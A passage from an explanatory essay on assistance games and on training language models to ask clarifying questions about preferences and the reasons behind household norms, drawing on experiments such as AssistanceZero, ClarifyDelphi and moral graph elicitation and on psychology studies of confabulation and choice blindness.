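The number η sets the balance. In one example, the instructive path visited both valuable areas. Across 500 random reward functions, with 3 or 10 features, robots that learned from instructive paths lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately.

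No real people took part, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the coordinator's plan. This matters because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, a robot's update depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if θ had been different. If an expert makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot can infer that θ is exactly 0.5, but if a teacher makes the same choice, it can infer only that θ is somewhere near 0.5.

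Teaching could also solve the shoes problem. A host whose reason is dirt could put on clean hard-soled shoes and walk across the hall while the robot watches. A host who cared about custom or noise wouldn't do this, so a single walk would show the robot that the reason is dirt. Ordinary visits never reveal the reason because an efficient host doesn't need to take this walk.

### How asking emerges

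In the game, a question is an action in A^R like any other, and asking it reduces the reward that both players share. A robot that plays well therefore asks when the value of information exceeds that reduction.

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two simulated agents that could not speak, but a form of question still appeared. The agents moved around a tiny L-shaped grid containing one object, and each could see only one square in any direction. They shared a reward of +1 for collecting the right kind of object and −1 for the wrong kind, and lost 0.1 whenever the "principal", which stood in for a person, moved. The principal always knew which kind was right, but the assistant knew in only half the games. The principal could not tell which games those were, so volunteering the information would often have wasted a move.

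After training, an assistant that lacked the information moved to where the principal could see it. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one further step towards it only if the assistant should collect it. The researchers had rewarded only the outcome. There were just eight possible games, and the agents had trained on all of them. The experiment therefore shows that asking can emerge from a shared reward, but gives little evidence of how often this would happen.

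It also shows that when the robot asks a question, the other player learns that the robot doesn't know the answer. A calculation of the robot's uncertainty alone would miss this effect. If a host can count on the robot to ask when it matters, the host doesn't have to explain every house custom in advance.

### An evening at the door

Suppose the host is expecting guests, and the robot starts with its usual probabilities for dirt, custom and noise. Most guests arrive in muddy hard-soled shoes, which all three reasons rule out, so the robot asks them to take their shoes off and doesn't need to question the host first. It also hangs up coats and carries the shoes to the rack without a question, since all three reasons permit this.

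The visitor with the ankle brace has a 0.3 probability of coming too. If she does, knowing the reason is worth 6, as before, and asking the host subtracts 1. The robot can ask at the start of the evening or wait.

| Plan | Expected gain over never asking |
|---|---|
| Ask at the start | 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Wait, and ask only if she arrives | 0.3 × (6 − 1) = 1.5 |

Waiting is better because the robot incurs the penalty for asking only if it needs the answer. But suppose the host will be asleep by the time she arrives, and waking them carries a penalty of 8. The robot wouldn't ask then, so waiting gains nothing and asking early is best. With these numbers, the robot should ask early if the penalty for asking later is more than about 3.3. It doesn't need a separate rule about bedtimes, because planning the whole evening at once determines when to ask.

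A robot that learns a reward function first and acts afterwards can't plan this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this approach as a game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. The robot gets no more information in the deployment phase, and they prove that it should then act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. If the robot had not asked the host during the learning phase, it would make the visitor with the brace take off her shoes even when the reason was dirt. To avoid that, it would have to ask in advance about every unusual visitor who might come. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that an assistant that combines learning and acting can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

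How much this matters depends on how well a system can foresee the cases it will face. In their household test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had REVOIR ask all its questions before it started cooking. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, which could mix questions with actions. A cook who already knows the dish can foresee most of the useful questions, but a robot at the door is less able to because it doesn't know who will come.

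### Building houses with 10^400 possible goals

For years researchers could solve these games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in a world based on the video game Minecraft. A person has the plan of a house, and an assistant tries to help build it without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with over 10^400 possible goals. The pair gains 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each wrong change.

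They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They concluded that it was struggling to learn both what the person wanted and how to act on it from the same noisy score. AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and the score of those games, but an assistant knows neither the person's goal nor what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. For the goal, the network predicts the probability of each type of block at every location. AssistanceZero then uses the predictions to simulate the future.

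The training also required a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight ways of modelling them. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their moves poorly. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning came closest to real builders, and the researchers used it to train and compare assistants on unfamiliar houses.

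| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Trained to predict builders' moves | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then fine-tuned to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants then built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were especially impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

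Some of the assistant's behaviour resembles the robot's at the door. Digging out the foundation requires very little knowledge of the finished house, so the assistant can do that while it watches for more information. But it can't ask questions, because its only actions are to move, to place or break a block, and to do nothing. The experiment shows that a machine can plan under uncertainty about a vast number of goals, but it doesn't show how well the machine would choose questions on that scale.

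### What the 1 − 1/e limit means

AssistanceZero works in practice but has no guarantee of near-optimal play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues obtained such a guarantee for a simpler game repeated over T rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward. The preference can change from round to round.

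Even small versions have a huge number of joint strategies. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The researchers compare what the players earn with what the best fixed pair would have earned:

regret = α × (total reward of the best pair) − (total reward earned).

The regret of their algorithms grows more slowly than T when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and over a long enough run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. If the best pair averaged 0.8 points per round, the players would be guaranteed an average of about 0.51.

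The same fraction appears in many problems with diminishing returns. Here, the assistant settles on one response to each action, which gives the person a menu of combinations to choose from as their preference changes. Each addition helps less when the menu is already long. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game of this kind, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for a class of problems that computer scientists consider intractable (RP = NP). This limits worst-case guarantees, so a particular household might do far better than 63%.

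The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too. The person must repeatedly compute good policies for both players and change them rarely enough for the assistant to keep up, which no host will do. The proof also assumes that the preferences don't react to what happens in the game, which rules out a host who changes their mind because the robot asked.

### Conversations as assistance games

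Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, rewards a model for single replies that human raters prefer, which discourages it from asking questions or expressing doubt. In an assistance game, each message would be an action and θ would be a written description of the user's task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the task was complete. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the model would have an incentive to ask questions.

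Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed REVOIR as a player in such a game. It needs no training and plans when the user makes a request. Its reward is the value of the final result minus penalties for making the user read questions, write answers and put up with wrong actions. They also found that more reasoning alone doesn't produce this behaviour. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini more reasoning effort under an ordinary prompt, it asked very few questions and seems to have used the extra effort to compose its answer.

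In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replaced the game's fixed θ with a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow and shrink. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" after a question from the assistant. A language model proposes possible sets of goals and compares them in pairs to judge which better fits the conversation. The assistant acts on sets that win enough of these comparisons, and can explore the others through further conversation. The researchers report that the method aligned better with users' intentions in shopping, household and coding tasks than assistants that don't track goals explicitly, but they don't claim that it is guaranteed to find the best action.

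*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead describes an assistant that doesn't try to infer the person's goal. It writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the person. A robot built this way might hang up the coats and leave the visitor with the ankle brace to the host. It wouldn't need to know the reason for the norm, but the host would have to come to the door whenever that reason mattered.

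### When the robot misreads the host

The usual objection to assistance games is that the robot needs an accurate model of how people act and answer questions. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) simulated people who were still learning which of several options they liked. A robot that had an accurate model of how these people learned could help them, but one that modeled them as already knowing what they liked and only occasionally choosing wrongly could leave them worse off than no help at all.

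Agents that train together can also develop habits that new partners don't share. Woodward and colleagues paired ten people with assistants that had learned alongside simulated principals in a fruit-collecting game. People scored higher with the assistant (4.2) than alone (3.8), but in 12% of games the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the remaining games the pairs did as well as two agents that had trained together, so the problem was the assistant's failure to understand the person.

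A wrong model can also stop the robot from asking. Suppose it assumes that a host whose reason is dirt would do the clean-shoes walk to show it 80% of the time, and that other hosts never would. The real host has never thought of doing the walk, so the robot sees no demonstration and lowers its probability of dirt from 0.5 to about 0.17. The value of asking about the visitor with the brace then falls from 6 to 2. If a question subtracts 3 from the reward, the robot skips it and asks the visitor to take off her shoes.

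The best reply is that an imperfect model can still be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues needed only 18 recorded sessions to produce an assistant that helped real people, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR still did well when its simulated user was inattentive. But placing blocks and stating preferences are easier to model than explaining a habit, and none of these experiments asked anyone for the reason behind a norm.

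### Where a reason fits in the game

In the formal game, a reason is only a label for a reward function. A host who keeps a shoe-free house in memory of a grandmother and one who does so for religious reasons have the same reward parameter θ if they would want the same thing in every situation. A robot doesn't need to tell these hosts apart to decide whom to let in with shoes on, but it would need to know the host's actual reason to explain the norm to a reluctant guest.

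How designers write θ determines how much of a reason it can represent. If θ gives a separate score to each kind of shoe, an answer of "noise" changes only those scores. If θ includes a weight on the noise that reaches the neighbour, the robot can work out that hard soles are harmless once the neighbour has moved away. Goals written in ordinary language, as Ma and colleagues write them, can represent even more of a reason, because the reason can be part of the goal.

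A harder problem is that the original game assumes the person knows θ from the start. Suppose a host says the rule is about noise, and the robot points out that the flat below has been empty for years. After some thought, the host keeps the rule because it makes the house feel calm. In the original game, either calm was the reason all along or the host never knew θ. Ma and colleagues draw on cognitive science research that suggests people construct preferences as they go. They let the set of goals change, so it can record the host's new answer, but the robot can't tell from it whether the host discovered a reason or invented one.

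### Several people with different reasons

A norm belongs to a group, so a robot that asks about one will often serve several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the robot combines their rewards, for example by adding them up. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, and people may gain by misleading the robot.

Suppose Ann wants the visitor with the brace to take off her shoes out of respect for custom, while Ben wants the visitor to be comfortable. Ann's reason is worth 3 points to her, and Ben's is worth 5 to him. If both report their reasons honestly, the visitor keeps her shoes on. If Ann instead says that dust from shoes makes her ill, and the robot counts illness as 8 points, the visitor has to take them off.

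No choice of procedure removes this temptation entirely. Fickinger and colleagues adapted a theorem about voting by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Their version applies when people care much less about what they do while teaching the robot than about what the robot does later. In that case, if a procedure involves no chance and gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, either one person decides the outcome or only two outcomes are possible.

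A partial remedy for lying about preferences is to have each person control the system for T turns and receive the reward from their own choices. The robot takes the option each person chose most often as their favourite, then makes one choice by majority or largest minority. Suppose someone's favourite is worth 0.6 to them and their next choice 0.5. To pass off the second as their favourite, they must avoid their real favourite on at least half their turns, losing 0.1 each time. They can gain at most 0.6 from the robot's decision, so with more than 12 turns each, they would lose more by lying than they could gain.

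Giving a spoken reason requires no such sacrifice, so Ann risks nothing by inventing an illness unless someone checks. Demonstrations also become a weaker safeguard when the robot will act many times on what it learns. If the robot made a hundred choices instead of one, each household member would need to take 1,200 turns, by the same calculation.

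## Training language models to ask clarifying questions

The robot at the door has so far chosen from a short list of questions and calculated the value of each. A language model can write any question, and nobody can calculate the value of every one it might write. Researchers have therefore trained models to ask clarifying questions, which seek missing information about a request or situation before the system acts or judges. This training requires a score that separates useful questions from useless ones, and the choice of score largely determines what a model learns to ask about.

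### Questions that could change a moral verdict

Delphi is a language model trained to label short descriptions of actions as bad, OK or good, using 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. It judges each description using only the details given, so it approves of offering someone a cup of coffee even though that person could be a toddler. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to ask about the missing circumstances.

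They began with questions from people. For each of 6,425 situations, five people imagined that a colleague had come to them for advice, and each wrote a question that would help them give it. A model learned to imitate these questions, and reinforcement learning then improved it through a repeated cycle. The model writes a question about a situation. Another model imagines two answers, one that strengthens the default judgement and one that weakens it. A third merges each answer with the situation into a single sentence, and Delphi gives the probability that each version is bad, OK or good. The question earns a reward according to how far apart Delphi's two sets of probabilities are:

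reward = H(average of the two sets) − average of H(each set),

where H is entropy, as before. This measure is called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The table works through two questions about the cup of coffee, with invented probabilities.

| Question | Imagined answer | Bad | OK | Good | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| | A toddler | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
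| When did you offer it? | In the morning | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| | Late at night | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

The first question scores much higher, so training makes the model more likely to ask questions like it. After training, the model can produce a question from the situation alone, without simulating possible answers.

The reward equals the information gain about Delphi's verdict if the two answers were equally likely. But few people offer coffee to toddlers. If one cup in a hundred went to a toddler, the answer to "Who did you offer it to?" would yield only about 0.06 bits. The reward doesn't account for how likely each answer is or include a penalty for asking, so ClarifyDelphi learned which answers could matter but not whether a question was worth people's time.

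### Why "why" is a strong default

Pyatkin and colleagues then asked people to rate questions about 500 new situations. The raters first screened out questions that were irrelevant or asked for nothing new. For each remaining question, they judged the situation and said whether they could think of an answer that would support their judgement, and one that would reverse it.

| Method | Could support | Could reverse | Both |
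|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 73% | 47% | 44% |
| Always ask why | 60% | 41% | 37% |
| Imitate people's questions, without reinforcement learning | 54% | 37% | 34% |

A model that always asked why did slightly better than one that had learned to vary its questions by imitating people. "Why did you lie to your friend?" is a useful question because the answer could be to save the friend's life or to take their money. But questions fitted to the situation did better still. For the situation "Jeff ignores the comment and laughs about it with his boss", four of the five people who wrote a question asked what the comment was. Knowing why Jeff laughed would help much less without knowing whether the comment was a joke or a threat.

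Choosing questions more strictly by their effect on Delphi's verdicts did not help. Another version wrote questions with up to 14 different openings and kept the one whose imagined answers shifted Delphi's judgement the most. Delphi changed its verdict after 33% of these answers, against 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but people could think of answers that would shift the judgement in both directions for only 35% of the questions. Training against a model's judgement can produce questions that affect the model's verdicts more than people's.

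Pyatkin and colleagues found that their model's why-questions mostly ask about the motives of the person in the situation. A model like this would ask the visitor at the door why she wants to keep her shoes on, and would learn about the ankle brace. Her answer may settle whether she can keep them on, but it doesn't explain why the household has the norm. The method uses Delphi's verdicts as a substitute for the norms, and no answer can change what Delphi has learned. The questions and much of the data also came from people in the United States, so Delphi may be a poor guide to customs elsewhere.

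A follow-up, *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to the reasons behind norms, although its model doesn't ask questions. The model was trained to write circumstances that make an action more or less acceptable, each with an explanation. For example, setting a fire is worse in a field of dry grass because it is likely to burn out of control, which is also a good reason for having a norm about fires. The collection has 578,000 such explanations covering 115,000 actions, and human raters judged 98.5% of a sample to be valid. A robot could use these explanations to think of reasons missing from its list. But because a model wrote them, they record what is generally plausible, and the robot can't learn from them which reason this host has.

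### Letting a model interview people

A capable model can ask sensible questions without special training. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to find out what a person wanted, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). For instance, someone who says they like articles about tennis might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and a follow-up question can show which they mean.

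GPT-4 talked to each person for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, which strings of text look like email addresses, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. It invented borderline cases and asked for verdicts in one version, asked yes-or-no questions in another, and asked open-ended questions in a third. It then predicted the person's verdicts on new cases. The study had 388 participants, including the groups that used older methods.

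The conversations improved GPT-4's predictions in all three subjects, though for email addresses only the borderline cases produced a significant improvement. In most comparisons, the conversations also worked better than having people write a paragraph describing their preferences, and people found them no more demanding. The evidence is weakest for the moral subject, where the advantage over the written paragraph was not statistically significant.

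In the bread test, GPT-4 asked one participant only for a yes or no, but the participant also gave reasons. They said stealing to feed a starving child was acceptable "bc its to help a child in need", but stealing from a closed shop was not, because it meant damaging the store. A robot that asks for a verdict may therefore sometimes get the reason too, with little extra trouble for the host.

People who wrote a paragraph tended to overestimate how much it covered. For articles, they rated its coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

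### Practising on simulated users

GATE relies on whatever questioning habits a model already has. Improving those habits through reinforcement learning takes a great many conversations, so developers usually have a second language model play the person. STaR-GATE, an early example from 2024, selects the simulated conversations that give the highest probability to the reply of an "oracle" that knows what the person wants (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*).

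More recent methods create training examples by hiding information. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from written profiles of people's taste in films. A language model sorts each profile from general to specific and writes a question about each item. The method then deletes the items one at a time, starting with the most specific. Each deletion produces a training example that pairs the remaining profile with the question that would recover the missing item. For example, if the method has just deleted a person's favourite directors, the right question is whether there are any directors whose films the person enjoys. The approach resembles the training of diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures by practising on pictures with added noise.

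Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on these examples. The model then asked a simulated user up to ten questions and built a profile from the answers. Training raised the profile's ROUGE score, which measures how closely its wording matches the true profile, from 0.40 to 0.68. The model learned to ask about broad topics such as genre before details such as humour and special effects.

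A simulated user answered the questions instead of real people. It had been trained to find the answers, and when the researchers replaced it with an ordinary Gemini model, more questions went unanswered and the scores fell. The scores therefore partly reflected the simulated user's training as well as the quality of the questions.

M R and colleagues trained an assistant on requests for images and then tested it with people. They took long descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, asks a simulated user questions and then writes its own full description. The simulated user has the original but gives only the detail that a question asks for. The reward is

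reward = hidden details recovered / hidden details.

The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Details that are easy to guess raise the reward of all the attempts alike, so the assistant improves mainly by asking better questions.

The paper presents clarification as a value-of-information problem. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, the kind of wood in the table matters more than the food. But the reward counts every hidden detail equally, so the assistant doesn't learn to ask what a picture is for. Weighting the details by a model's estimate of their importance barely changed the results, although those estimates may not reflect what a particular user needs.

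In the test with people, 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wished, up to 15.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated user** | | |
| Hidden details recovered without questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| Hidden details recovered with one question per detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |
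| **Real people** | | |
| Questions answered per round | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged per round | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Seconds per round | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

When it couldn't ask questions, the trained assistant recovered no more than the untrained one, so its advantage came from learning to ask. With real people, it nearly doubled the average gain in similarity, though both gains are small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they had to read and write more.

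The trained assistants were worse at deciding when to stop. When M R and colleagues left that decision to them in the simulations, the assistants stopped asking too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. They had learned what to ask from the reward, but a fixed schedule had set how much they asked.

### Answers that leave more to clarify

All of these methods assume that the person already has the missing information. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, studied people who were still working out what they meant. Their system, AttriFy, helps a user turn a vague quality such as "originality" into something a computer can measure in a set of essays. It prompts existing models and does not train them to ask questions.

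AttriFy decides whether to ask by estimating how many different things a description could mean. A language model writes ten ways of applying the description, and the system scores their variety from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, it only asks questions. Between 30 and 65, it proposes a way to measure the described quality, then asks for more detail. At 30 or below, it proposes a measure and invites the user to suggest another. For 50 descriptions of essays, the scores correlated at 0.74 with people's ratings of how open to interpretation each description was.

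Thirty-two people used both AttriFy and an ordinary chat with a language model that could build the same kinds of measure. They reported no significant difference in how well the two helped them clarify their intentions. Some valued AttriFy's questions, and one said they "provoked my thought process". Another complained that the system got stuck on whether they preferred ambiguity or a story with no loose ends, a question that didn't interest them. A third participant felt they were running into "its fundamental absence of taste".

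More answers didn't reliably make descriptions clearer. From one answer to the next on the same topic, the score fell 89 times and rose 85 times. One participant first asked for strong reasoning, then for empirical evidence, credible sources and properly integrated findings. Each addition gave more detail about what they wanted, yet the score rose from 39 to 62.

The same could happen with the reason for a norm. As with the pram, a robot that is told the reason is "respect" may still need a verdict, and asking why again could make matters worse.

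### Interviews about values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe moral graph elicitation, a method of interviewing people directly about what their rules are for. They tried it with a sample of 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Participants said what the chatbot should consider in its reply, and GPT-4 interviewed them about their answers.

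Many people start from a rule or a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". GPT-4 could then ask what good thing the rule is meant to enable, or what they pay attention to in similar choices. If they struggled to answer, it asked about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. These questions help people find a reason in their own experience when they can't state it directly.

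GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card", a list of what the person pays attention to when making a choice based on that value. The list leaves out purely practical criteria. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects something they care about. Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied with it, and 97% ended up with one.

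Some cards about abortion show why the researchers wanted to get past slogans. One criterion was to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing any agenda. Another was to help her find wiser and more experienced people in her life. Klingefjord and colleagues associate the first with the political left and the second with the right, but a chatbot could follow both in the same reply.

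The second stage compares the values. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one value to another and explains what they learned. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most say yes, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by their links, then ranks the values. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, both judgements count in favour of D.

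The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgements. In one part of the graph, participants agreed that it was wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints. Women who had had or considered an abortion most often gave "Informed Autonomy" as their value. As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose towards the top of the graph's ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can bring out relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance.

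About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. Satisfaction was also higher than in two comparison exercises where people voted on short statements.

These ratings are good evidence that people accepted the procedure, but weaker evidence that the graph records their reasons. GPT-4 worded the cards and wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so people may have agreed partly because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Researchers could test for it by writing stories that present the reverse change as a gain in wisdom and seeing whether people accept those less often.

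They also tested whether the values generalized. Participants saw six values, some from interviews about their own question and some from interviews about the other two, and picked the ones they thought wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the values from their own question and 38.3% of those from the others. The values therefore seem to carry over to new situations, though the system had selected all six partly for their similarity to the participant's own value.

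Klingefjord and colleagues intended the graph to guide training. A developer would look up the highest-ranked value for a situation and reward replies that attend to the things on its card. In the 2024 paper, they only gave GPT-4 the cards as instructions in a demonstration. They were fine-tuning a model on a larger graph but did not yet know whether people would prefer the result.

### Respondents who always have an answer

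A simulated user is much easier to interview than a person. The one in the film experiment answers from a finished profile, and the one in the image experiment has the complete description. ClarifyDelphi's answer model generates a plausible motive for almost anything. None of them has to work out the reasons behind a view, and none is likely to state a rule and then contradict it, as the participant with the email addresses did.

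In their GATE study, Li and colleagues compared real respondents with invented people played by GPT-4, including followers of particular moral theories such as Kant's. The simulations predicted fairly well which questioning methods would work best with real people for articles and email addresses, but not for the bread-stealing cases. Unlike most people, someone who follows a single theory in every case has a reason for each verdict.

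Practice with simulated users did carry over to real people when the subject was images, but those participants could look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer. The simulated users lost patience at a point set in advance, whereas real people stopped sooner when the assistant asked better questions. M R and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough, and that future simulations should reflect this.

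The largest risk in training a model to ask about norms is that it will overvalue asking why, like the robot that treated every answer as correct. If its simulated hosts always have the true reason written in their profiles, the model will learn to expect a useful answer and keep asking real hosts who don't know the reason.

In the film experiment, the simulated user answers "I don't know" when its profile contains nothing relevant, and the system records this as "No Preference". That may be reasonable for special effects, but at the door the system would be treating a host who can't explain the norm as someone who doesn't mind whether guests follow it.

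Developers could make simulated hosts harder to question by generating a host's verdicts from one reason and having the host state a different reason, or none. A model would then do well in training only if it sometimes checked a stated reason against a verdict. For example, it could ask a host who gives dirt as the reason for a no-shoes rule whether clean hard-soled shoes may stay on.

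## When people cannot give the reason, or give a wrong one

People sometimes confabulate, meaning they sincerely give a reason that was not the real basis for what they did. For example, a host who says a no-shoes rule is about dirt, but turns away a guest in clean shoes, is probably confabulating rather than lying. Household members may also mislead a robot on purpose if they have something to gain. In other households, nobody knows what the norm achieves, or it achieves nothing directly, or the residents follow it for different reasons. A robot that asks why may get a confident answer in any of these households, and it has to decide how much to rely on that answer.

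### The stockings on the right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Position also affected choices in a survey of 378 people about four nightgowns.

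People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, yet 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain their own responses, they judge what would plausibly have caused them. In one of their tests, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages didn't change how moved the readers were. Yet readers who had seen the passages said they had added to the scene's effect, and readers who hadn't seen them predicted almost exactly the same thing. If hosts explain their habits the way an outsider would, a robot gains very little by asking why, because a language model could have guessed the explanation.

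The studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to be right when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible, such as mud on a pale carpet. Critics who reanalysed a related study by Nisbett concluded that its participants had access to their own mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection should be expected to reveal only the process.

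That distinction matters here because the robot needs to know the norm's justification, not its cause. A host who picked up a no-shoes rule from their parents can still truthfully say it is about dirt, if they would let clean shoes in. So the robot should judge a stated reason by how well it predicts what the host would allow.

### Defending the opposite opinion

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick from stage magic to test how firmly people hold the views they explain. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current controversies, such as government surveillance of email. Everyone then read three of their answers aloud and explained them.

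Two of those three statements now meant the opposite, because a slip of paper with the original wording had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a reversed version underneath. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, even though people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong were counted as having noticed. Fifty-three percent argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, so clearly that three raters who didn't know the original rating all agreed on which side they were on. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. People with extreme ratings on a particular statement noticed more often, but even at the very ends of the scale they missed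 31% of the reversals.

This effect, called choice blindness, also occurs outside moral questions. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

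A robot should therefore trust a host's explanation of a norm only slightly more when it is fluent. Reading an answer back for confirmation is also a weaker check than it seems. If the robot has recorded "hard soles" where the host said "soft soles", the host may explain what is good about hard soles. Asking for verdicts instead of reasons doesn't fully avoid the problem either, because these participants failed to recognize their own verdicts.

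Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the original opinions weren't real, since that would mean half of Swedes have no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that the reversals may show an openness to change that is otherwise hard to observe.

### Verdicts without reasons

Some people hold a firm verdict they can't defend, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues called moral dumbfounding. In their best-known story, written so that nobody is harmed, adult siblings Julie and Mark have protected sex while travelling together. Participants would condemn the act, run out of reasons, and still condemn it. Haidt's group also reported that a distracting task left more people without reasons but didn't change their verdicts, as one would expect if people reach the verdict before they look for reasons.

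Royzman, Kim and Leeman dispute this reading in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). A participant who doesn't believe the story's assurance that no harm was done has a good reason to object. Of the 14 participants in their replication who had no supporting reason, only 3 still disapproved. True dumbfounding may therefore be much rarer than the original work suggested.

This criticism applies to robots too. A robot that asks "but these shoes are clean, so what is the objection?" is assuming there is no dirt, and a host who falls silent may just doubt that the shoes are clean. The robot should still follow the host's verdict and keep roughly the same beliefs about the reason.

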